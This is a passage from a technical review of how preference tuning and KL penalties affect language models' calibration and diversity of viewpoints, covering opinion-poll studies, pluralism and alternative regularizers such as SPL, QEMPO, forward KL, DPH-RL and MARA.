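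The chat format had a large effect. Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the bare prompts that the base models had received. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so they conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. By subtraction, though, removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the extra confident errors for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. In the MMLU experiment, where every answer was a single letter, the chat format explained only about a sixth of the rise in ECE.

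Huang and colleagues also sampled ten new responses to each question that a model had answered confidently but incorrectly. In 68% of cases, the tuned models repeated the same false answer. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 on tuned models, compared with 0.78 on base models. If this holds more widely, users of tuned models can no longer rely on disagreement between samples as a sign that the model may be wrong.

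However, the sampling settings favoured repetition. The temperature was 0.7, and the top-p cut-off of 90% removed every alternative to any token with a probability above 90%. Responses selected for high confidence consist mostly of such tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues ran their 50-sample tests at temperature 1, so their evidence of overconfidence doesn't have this weakness.

### Does a stronger KL penalty help?

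DPO's objective includes a KL penalty, so the Mistral-7B comparison shows that including the penalty isn't enough to keep a model calibrated. The comparison has only one DPO model, so it can't show how calibration depends on β. The ideal solution should be close to calibrated at a large β if the reference model is, and overconfident at a small β, where it can give the same evidence ten times its proper weight.

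Huang and colleagues varied β in DPO. The ECE was 0.389 at β = 0.05 and 0.370 at β = 0.20, so a penalty four times as strong made little difference. The change would be much larger under the ideal solution. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model is neutral, the ideal solution gives the preferred answer 99.97% of the time at β = 0.05 and 88% of the time at β = 0.20.

Part of the explanation may lie in how DPO learns from data. For a single comparison, the loss is

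−log σ( β × m )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If a pair of answers appears only once in the data, with one winner, the loss keeps falling as m grows, at any positive β. DPO fits such a pair with 95% certainty when m is about 59 nats at β = 0.05 and about 15 nats at β = 0.20. Either shift is more than enough to make a model nearly certain, if it falls on the choice of answer and not on the wording. In practice, training may stop long before m gets that large, and then β has less influence on the result. Huang and colleagues report that limiting the growth of such gaps reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO, which fits this explanation.

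A second test comes from a narrow task, sexism detection. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train several agents to judge texts from different perspectives. The agents disagreed too often, in 93.9% of cases at β = 0.1 and 72.5% at β = 0.5, where a higher β means a stronger KL penalty. The paper concludes that the penalty reduces the excess disagreement but does not remove it, and that the objective itself causes the problem.

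In both tests, a larger β helped somewhat, but no value in the tested range solved the problem. Neither test measured answer frequencies over many samples, so β's effect on the kind of calibration Nakkiran and colleagues studied could be larger or smaller.

### What a change of temperature can repair

If a tuned model is uniformly overconfident, raising the temperature may be enough to correct it. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 2.5, which worked for Kadavath and colleagues, probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% for four options become 57%, 19%, 15% and 9%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. If training has sharpened every distribution by the same power, a single temperature reverses the sharpening exactly.

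Tuning may change a model's confidence by different amounts on different questions. Suppose a model is 99% confident on two sets of questions but is right 99% of the time on one and 50% on the other. A single temperature lowers its confidence equally on both, so it can't correct the second set without making the model underconfident on the first. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, so they trained a small component to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. These corrections can help a user judge how far to trust an answer, but they don't make the model give other answers more often.

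Raising the temperature while the model writes changes its answers but is a poor way to bring back those that training has made rare. Suppose the original model answered "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, and training has cut "No" to 0.1%. A temperature of 2.5 raises "No" only to about 6%, and returning it to 40% would take a temperature of 17. If training has instead made "No" the likelier answer, no temperature can restore the original order.

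Raising the temperature causes a worse problem in long text, because it affects every token and not only the one that decides the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the software can compare the four letters and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, but in free text any token can be sampled. Suppose that at some position the model gives one sensible token 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 others. At T = 2.5 the sensible token's probability falls to about 1.6%, so the response would turn into gibberish long before it could express a different view. Real distributions are less even than this, but the many unlikely tokens still limit how far anyone can raise the temperature.

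The extra randomness may not make the model express more doubt, even where the text stays readable. *Relying on the Unreliable* raised the temperature to its maximum, and the models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt.

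## Diversity of viewpoints on contested questions

Contested questions have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's. Opinion polls are convenient for this because they have fixed options, so researchers don't have to sort free text into positions.

### Tuned models in opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and recorded the probability of each option. One model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of the groups the model resembled. The models are long obsolete, but later studies still build on the method.

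Each model's score is based on how far its probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match people's answers, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares text-davinci-003 with davinci, an OpenAI base model, though the two may differ in more than their tuning.

| Survey respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
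| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from liberals than the base model was. It had converged on the most common opinion of liberals and moderates and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups.

The score also favors models that spread their probability evenly. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options. A model that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67, while a model that gives each option 25%, whatever the public thinks, scores 0.83. This may be why the small base model ada scored higher than the much larger davinci for every ideological and income group. Some of the base models' lead may therefore come from spreading probability evenly rather than from estimating public opinion accurately.

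Sorensen and colleagues found a similar pattern using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. Gemma 7B's distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after, and its distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The two countries' answers were 0.26 apart, about half the tuned model's distance from either. For more recent models, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that the instruction-tuned version was worse calibrated than the pretrained one in all ten of its Gemma and Qwen comparisons.

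### Three ways to represent disagreement

A poll tests only distributional pluralism, the match between a model's answers and those of a population. A close match is useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey before paying for respondents. Sorensen and colleagues describe two other ways a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable positions in one response, suits a person who wants advice. It needs room for a long answer, and it creates false balance if the response presents a poorly supported claim as a serious position. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, though they note that language models struggle to do this.

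A *steerably pluralistic* model argues for or against letting 16-year-olds vote, depending on which side the user requests. This helps with personalized writing and debate practice. Somebody still has to decide which views users may request, and a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype.

One model may not be able to do all of this at once. For example, if it always presents both sides, its answers won't match a population in which most people pick one side. A KL penalty most directly affects distributional pluralism, because it compares the probabilities of different answers to the same prompt. It protects steerability only if the training prompts include requests for particular views, or if staying close to the reference model on other prompts happens to help.

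### Both sides in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning mostly moves variety from across several answers into a single longer answer. They gave 434 short, controversial questions to Llama 2 7B and its tuned chat version, drew five responses to each, and had GPT-4 label every response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly gave both. Its responses to the same question also agreed with one another more often and were about eleven times as long as the base model's.

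Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. On 50 open-ended questions, when a base response contained something the chat response lacked, the base response was usually unhelpful. If this also holds for contested topics, someone who reads only one answer may learn about more views from the tuned model, even though asking it again adds little.

The evidence has weak points. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and it could easily give a low rating to a blunt one-line statement of an unpopular view. The label "both" doesn't show how fairly a response treats each side or whether both deserve to be included, and one of the controversial questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

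Lake and colleagues also showed that a base model, given suitable examples and hints, can write answers very similar to the chat model's. To show that tuning had only rearranged the views, one would also need to show that the tuned model is steerable enough to still produce the one-sided answers on request.

### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues measured both default answers and steerability using 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. Each question offers two actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For each value, they trained one copy of the model towards each end, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

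The table gives Llama-3.1's averages on three measures. The *default* is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt asks for neither side. *Steerability* is the share on which it picks the requested action both when instructed to take one side and when instructed to take the other. *Recognition* is the share on which it can tell which action expresses which value.

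| Stage | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side almost regardless of instructions. For the last row, Dierking and colleagues tried to repair the narrowed model by training it only to identify which action matched a stated value. The model became steerable again, and its default changed little. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and still leave it able to take the other side. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

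The default measure counts which action is more likely, not by how much, so a model that split 51–49 towards the trained side on every question would score 100%. It shows that the model came to lean the same way across questions, but not that it was left with only one answer to each.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment on 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before this training, Llama-3.1 already took the liberal side on 82% of the test questions, and its steerability was only 46%. SFT towards one group lowered steerability to 31%, even though it raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognize the other side's answer can't fully explain the drop in steerability.

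### What the KL penalty protected

The DPO runs test the penalty most directly. Dierking and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 2, and the model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every value. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A strong penalty preserved the model's ability to take the other side on request but didn't keep the default balanced. The training data always preferred the same side, so DPO's loss kept rewarding a wider gap between the two.

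The RLHF results were less clear. The default was on the trained side for 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and for 90% at β = 0.02. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker, as it did with DPO. When the models answered in their own words, the pattern reversed. On a seven-point scale for following the requested view, the original model scored 6.3, models trained at β = 0.1 scored 4.3, and those trained at β = 0.001 scored 5.4.

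A likely reason is that the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed actions, so nothing stopped the model from drifting towards other text. At β = 0.1, the trained models put just 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and about three in ten of their free-form answers were malformed. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a penalty on whole responses.

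Dierking and colleagues also made the training data less one-sided by reversing the preferred action on some questions. When they reversed a quarter, the reward model still favoured the majority side on nearly every question, and the default at β = 0.001 was as one-sided as with unanimous data. The reward had already stopped reflecting the minority view before the KL-regularized objective could amplify any majority. When they reversed 45%, the reward models favoured the majority side on about two-thirds of unseen questions, and the default was on that side for 70%.

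### Did the views move or disappear?

These results support Lake and colleagues on one point, that SFT made the opposing view harder for Llama-3.1 to reach but did not remove it. When instructed to take the side opposed to its training in free-form writing, the model still scored 5.1 out of 7 after SFT, where 4 is neutral. It could argue for a view that it almost never selected in multiple choice.

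The default answers don't fit their account. If tuning generally combined views into one response, the free-form defaults should have stayed near 4. They moved to 6.1, well towards the trained side, because the answers in the training data always took a side. Llama 2 Chat's training presumably favoured long, even-handed answers. Whether training moves variety into a single answer seems to depend on what it rewards. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses this by training a small model with RLHF to present several perspectives.

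Polls and free-form questions can also give different results for the same model. A multiple-choice poll doesn't let the model present both sides, so a model that normally gives balanced answers can still put 99% of its probability on one option.

A cautious, centrist answer can sound balanced and still leave out serious views at either end of the political spectrum. *POW* (2025) used writing tasks to test which political positions models would express, and most models seemed unable to present the perspectives of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. The range of positions models would discuss varied by provider. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models covering more of the legitimate viewpoints tended to be rated less politically neutral.

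Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one value at a time, whereas commercial training mixes many goals, so their figures don't estimate how much steerability a released model has lost. But the loss they measured is consistent with *Spectrum Tuning*, which found that released instruction-tuned models adapted poorly to examples in the prompt.

### Random variation and real disagreement

A model can vary its answers without representing different points of view. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to distinguish the two by simulating populations of people with pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned on preferences and one not. In one task, each of 150 simulated people twice named the colour they associated with a word. If the people see the word differently, each person's two answers should be more alike than the answers of two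 different people. Otherwise, the population is one noisy opinion repeated.

On a measure of this gap, real people scored 15.8 and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by only about 0.5 on average, so most of the shortfall already existed in the comparison models, nearly all of which had been through SFT. A KL penalty for moving away from such a model could not have prevented a shortfall the model already had.

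In a second task, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering method to estimate how likely it was that a population held more than one concept of each item. Among real people, the probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. The models generally showed no such increase for politicians, and preference tuning lowered their probabilities by about 8 percentage points. The models' simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people did, but little of this disagreement formed coherent alternative views.

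Raising the temperature added less diversity than changing the prompt. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences in the prompt increased diversity more than describing a person's age, job and home town. The extra randomness that an entropy bonus rewards is therefore a poor substitute for a range of views.

### Whose views a KL penalty would preserve

Even a penalty that worked perfectly would preserve only the reference model's spread of positions. That spread comes from SFT's example answers and from the pretraining text, where a view's frequency depends on how many people hold it and how much they write. If 10% of people each write ten times as much as each of the others, they produce 53% of the text.

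Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, which roughly matched the known demographics of the contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the match doesn't prove the raters caused the shift. Base and tuned models alike represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group modestly improved how well it represented that group, but the differences between groups remained.

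The training text, the raters and the public can thus have three different distributions of opinion, and β balances only the first two. Suppose the public splits evenly on a question, 70% of the reference model's answers support side A, and 60% of raters prefer side B. Under the ideal solution, about 70% of answers support A when β is very large, 61% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 0.1. Some β between 0.1 and 1 would match the public's even split, but only by coincidence, since the objective doesn't include public opinion.

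### Should answers be proportional?

Suppose 30% of adults believe that antibiotics kill viruses, and 30% think 16-year-olds should be able to vote. If a distributionally pluralistic model were asked about either claim, 30% of its answers would be yes.

If a model matched the public's spread of answers on whether antibiotics work on viruses, it would misinform three users in ten. Giving both sides equal weight in one response would also mislead. The sensible default is to say that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A researcher planning a health campaign might want answers in the public's proportions to simulate the public, but can ask for them explicitly.

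The case for proportional answers is much stronger on the voting age. A model that gives everyone the same opinion could push many people in one direction, and Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that opinionated advice from language models affects users' judgments. Proportional answers would at least not favour one side more than the public already does. They also suit settings that require short answers, such as simulated polls.

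But each user would get one randomly chosen opinion, probably without knowing it, and might get the opposite one by asking again. It is also hard to decide which population to match, since a poll of adults leaves out 16-year-olds. Santurkar and colleagues warn that exactly matching public opinion may be undesirable because it can reproduce people's prejudices, and they don't want developers to treat their score as a target. A response that explains the main arguments on each side is more useful to someone deciding what to think about the voting age than the opinion of a randomly chosen voter.

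A good model therefore has to treat the two questions differently, even though public opinion splits the same way on both. Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus can distinguish between them.

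## Changing the regularizer or the target distribution

When the optimal solution to the training objective is too narrow, better optimization can't widen it, so several research groups have changed the objective. Some give entropy its own weight, separate from closeness to the reference model. Others replace the reverse KL with a different divergence, or alter the reward so that good answers become equally likely. Most of these methods work on whole strings, so a wider target distribution doesn't always produce a wider range of answers.

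### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that favours text likely under the reference model, and β sets the weight of both. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in *Soft Preference Learning* (SPL), which maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] + α H(π) + β E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

In this formula α is the total weight on entropy. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty, and a larger α has the same effect as adding a separate entropy bonus of weight α − β. The target distribution is proportional to

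π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp( r(x, y) / α )

SPL raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/α, while the ordinary KL penalty raises them to the power 1/β. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the reference model is neutral, SPL's target at α = 1 gives that answer 80% of the time, compared with 99.9999% under the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues call the result at α = 1 proportional representation, but the match is exact only if β = 0 or the reference model gives the answers equal probability. Otherwise the target also includes a factor of π_ref^β. This factor makes little difference when the reference probabilities are similar. If the reference model already splits 55/20/15/10 on the income-inequality survey, the target at β = 0.1 is about 58/19/14/9. The reference probabilities of long texts can differ much more. If raters like two replies equally but the reference model's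 log-probability for one of them is 50 nats lower, that reply is about 150 times rarer in the target, also at β = 0.1.

The proportions also hold between individual strings rather than positions, so SPL favours positions with more wordings, as any entropy bonus does. For example, raters and the reference model might favour two positions equally, where one has 4 equally likely wordings and the other has 100. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL would give the first position 5% of the probability and the second 95%.

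### Temperature for whole responses

SPL's target equals the ordinary target raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. The usual sampling temperature rescales each token's probabilities separately. The two give the same result if the choice of one token never affects the probabilities of later ones, but in real text it does.

Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Yes" it writes its usual sentence 90% of the time and each of ten unusual sentences 1% of the time. After "No" it always writes the same sentence.

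| Response | Original | Token temperature 2 | Whole-response temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual "Yes" sentence | 54% | 27% | 34% |
| "No" sentence | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Ten odd "Yes" sentences together | 6% | 28% | 36% |

The token temperature reverses the original order of the two sentences, making the "No" sentence more likely than the usual "Yes" sentence. A whole-response temperature always keeps individual responses in their original order, which Slocum and colleagues count as an important advantage. But it doesn't keep odd text rare. The ten odd sentences gain even more probability in the last column, because a whole-response temperature raises the probability of openings that can continue in many ways.

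In their experiments, SPL nevertheless degraded text far less than a high token temperature did. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences with β fixed at 0.1, raised α/β from 1 to as much as 11, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine pairings. When they added sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens, SPL still beat every alternative in six of the nine. One diversity measure is fairly close to viewpoint diversity, since a language model rated how much the responses in groups of four disagreed logically.

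Quality did fall at high values of α/β, but the responses never became mostly nonsense. The formula for the target doesn't explain this. A likely reason is that SPL used a DPO-style loss, which compares pairs of sensible responses from a dataset:

−log σ( α log( π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) ) − β log( π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

where y₁ is the preferred response. A larger α leads the model to keep the two responses closer in probability, but no part of the loss rewards it for writing gibberish.

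Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helps a model that can make many attempts at a problem. They trained another Mistral-7B model and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL's success rate with 128 attempts was 10% higher than standard DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised token temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match the success rate standard DPO reached with 128. The hard problems are only part of a sample of 200, so the 4% lead may reflect just a few problems.

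SPL also improved calibration. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the DPO model was clearly worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from, but a modest increase in α/β made it better calibrated than the SFT model without reducing accuracy. However, both tests measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary temperature can have much the same effect when the answer is a single token. They did not test calibration over the meanings of free-form answers, where a whole-response temperature might help more. There is also no reason to expect the α that best represents raters' opinions to give well-calibrated answers about facts.

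### Matching the raters without a reference model

Xiao and colleagues began with the distribution they wanted and worked backwards to the regularizer. In *preference matching*, the model should give each response with probability proportional to exp(r), which is its share of the raters' choices. Suppose training maximizes the average of r + R(p), where p is the model's probability for a response and R is the unknown regularizer. At the best solution, the derivative condition is

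r + R(p) + p R′(p) = constant

If p is proportional to exp(r), then r is log p plus a constant. Substituting this gives

d/dp [ p R(p) ] = −log p + constant

and integrating gives

R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p

Neither C₁ nor C₂ affects training, because their average contributions are the same for every model. This leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model, which is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping ordinary RLHF early can't achieve the same thing, because its target remains biased however long training lasts.

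Without a reference model, preference matching had trouble producing readable text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with preference matching and 5.48 with RLHF. A uniform prior has this weakness because a reward model trained only on sensible text doesn't reliably give gibberish low rewards.

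They therefore developed a conditional version, which divides responses into meaningful and meaningless text and heavily penalizes the meaningless text. This in effect brings back a reference distribution that treats all meaningful text alike. They tested it by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model and the preference distribution implied by the reward model, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but a large mismatch remains. Because the benchmark is the reward model itself, the result doesn't show that the trained model matches people's preferences any better where the reward model misjudges them.

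### Raising or lowering the entropy

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* proposes QEMPO, a method that maximizes entropy while requiring an average reward at least as high as ordinary RLHF's. The target distribution is proportional to exp(λr), where λ depends on how strict the reward requirement is. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model. Its target distribution has the same form as SPL's, and its DPO-style loss is identical to SPL's except for the names of the coefficients.

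The table gives results for two of the four models tested. Diversity is the average of scores for vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and GPT-4o judged quality.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: diversity / quality | Llama-3.1-8B: diversity / quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 / 7.78 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.8 / 7.82 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.7 / 7.92 | 39.2 / 7.84 |
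| QEMPO-KL | 38.3 / 7.96 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

SPL was the most diverse method on Qwen and the worst by both measures on Llama. The paper concludes that SPL is unstable, but SPL and QEMPO-KL have the same loss, so any difference between them must come from the coefficients or chance. A more cautious conclusion is that SPL is sensitive to its settings. On all four models, QEMPO's gain over the ordinary penalty was larger in vocabulary than in meaning, though the two scores may not be on comparable scales.

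When QEMPO was trained on newly sampled answers to mathematics problems, entropy rose too far and rewards fell sharply. When an answer gets no reward, training can still improve the objective by making the model more random. Restricting the entropy term to correct answers, an idea close to the effective entropy of Fu and colleagues, stabilized training. QEMPO then did about as well as the ordinary penalty on single attempts and better as the number of attempts grew, especially on harder problems.

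Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, made the same change to DPO, but mainly to reduce entropy. They multiply the entropy part of the KL penalty by a factor, which corresponds to α/β in SPL. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1 to get better text, and a factor below 1 builds this sharpening into training. With a Mistral-7B model, factors of 0.9 and 0.95 gave slightly higher average scores than standard DPO on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The largest gain in mathematics, from 26.4% to 28.8%, was about as large as the variation between training runs.

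Factors below 1 also improved pass@k on GSM8K, which seems to conflict with SPL's results. But the studies used different values of β, and Omura and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature for each model and scored the whole test, whereas SPL helped only on the hard problems. On HumanEval, a factor of 1.1 did better with more than 100 attempts. The best amount of entropy therefore depends on the problem's difficulty and the number of attempts.

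### A forward KL penalty

Another approach keeps a single penalty but changes how it measures distance. An *f-divergence* between distributions p and q has the form

D(p ‖ q) = Σ q(y) f( p(y) / q(y) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Both directions of the KL divergence belong to this family. So does the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. The forward KL is a natural candidate for preserving variety because it becomes infinite if the trained model drops an answer that the reference model gives.

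GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the target for a forward KL penalty, β KL(π_ref ‖ π):

β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. When rewards are equal, the formula keeps the reference model's odds, just as a reverse KL penalty does. When rewards differ, the two penalties lead to very different targets. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability. The table shows how often the target gives the less popular answer.

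| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 0.36% |

A forward KL penalty helps because, once β is small, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But no single β makes the target match the raters in every case, because an 80–20 split requires β = 0.74 and a 60–40 split requires β = 0.97. Xiao and colleagues say that no switch to a general f-divergence removes the bias.

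Protecting unpopular answers also protects wrong ones. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a question are wrong, and a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, wrong answers still make up 4.8% of the forward KL target, compared with 0.005% of the reverse KL target.

GX-Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that training with a forward KL penalty behaves like ordinary forward KL fitting. Ordinary fitting means running SFT on samples from the target, so that the model learns to cover everything in them. Nobody can sample directly from a target that depends on the reward, although training only on a model's high-reward answers is a rough substitute. A forward KL penalty instead measures distance from the reference model, while a separate term maximizes reward. They prove that the gradient of this combined objective is not, in general,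 a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target. They write that the penalty "may not be mass covering", meaning that it may fail to give every good answer a substantial probability.

### Forward KL as rehearsal

The best results for the forward KL come from *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DPH-RL, applies the penalty and the reward to different problems. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If it usually succeeds, the problem goes into a rehearsal set, along with a correct answer that the model wrote. The remaining problems form an exploration set.

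The model trains on the reward without a penalty on the exploration set, and only minimizes a divergence from the original model on the rehearsal set. With the forward KL, the rehearsal loss is −log π(y) for the stored answer plus a constant, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using problems from the Bird benchmark. Spider is a second benchmark with different databases. The last row gives results for a variant that applied both the reward and the JS divergence to every problem.

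| Training | Bird: one answer | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: one answer | Spider: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| JS divergence on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results. DPH-RL did better than the reverse KL on unfamiliar tasks. It was about five points ahead in pass@16 on Spider, and the gap was wider when Li and colleagues tested the database models on mathematics. The original model's average pass@k in mathematics was 60.4%. It fell to 48.5% after training with a reverse KL penalty, but was 61.0% after DPH-RL with a forward KL.

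Besides changing the direction of the divergence, DPH-RL stores answers before training and separates the problems into two sets, so rehearsal itself could account for much of the gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their forward KL version can be seen as a form of experience replay, which also reduced forgetting in work by Li, Galhotra and Cardie.

These results don't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who warn about a reward and a penalty acting on the same prompt. The model in the last row of the table comes closest to that case. It had the highest pass@16 of any trained model but the lowest accuracy on Bird with one answer.

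Pass@k counts the problems a model can solve, not the different answers or methods it can produce. Rehearsal also requires deciding which answers are worth storing. For a contested question, one could store samples of every position the original model takes, but that would preserve the original proportions, including any bias towards one side.

### Giving every good answer the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a larger change. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. For a good response, one whose reward is at least τ, the new reward is

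r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

where the anchor z is the good response that the reference model finds most likely. In practice, the software chooses z from the current batch of samples. The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting the new reward into the target formula gives

π_ref(y) × exp( new reward / β ) = π_ref(z) × exp( r(z) / β )

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every good response has the same probability in the target.

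The model in the earlier example answers "Name one Spanish-speaking country" with Spain 60% of the time, Mexico 30% and Bolivia 0.1%. With Spain as the anchor and β = 0.1, MARA gives Spain no bonus, Mexico 0.07 and Bolivia 0.64. If each answer has only one wording, each of the three has about a third of the probability in the target distribution. MARA therefore discards any uncertainty reflected in the original percentages.

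The bonus also cancels the reference model's influence among good responses. Above the threshold, only an entropy bonus of weight β affects their relative probabilities. MARA is therefore close to QEMPO's repaired version, which also rewards entropy only among correct answers. It shares that version's limitation of measuring variety in wording rather than in answers.

With MARA's modified reward, the model kept generating both numbers in many runs of the 1-or-2 experiment, where each answer had only one accepted form. A harder test used MARA to train Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model, then evaluated its responses to creative questions. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Since a reward model has no natural threshold for a good response, MARA used an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch as the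 threshold.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a second model | n-gram diversity (EAD) | Embedding diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

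MARA increased n-gram diversity the most, but its embedding diversity stayed below that of the untrained model. The reverse KL version had the lowest embedding diversity in the table. One would expect this from an objective that spreads probability over strings, although the trained models differ in embedding diversity only within the margin of error.

The results in the last column, which counts functionally distinct responses and so comes closer to counting answer classes, are more encouraging. The forward KL version leads RLOO by 0.74, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure, so the gain is plausible but not firmly established. The reverse KL version's lead over the untrained model is well within the noise.

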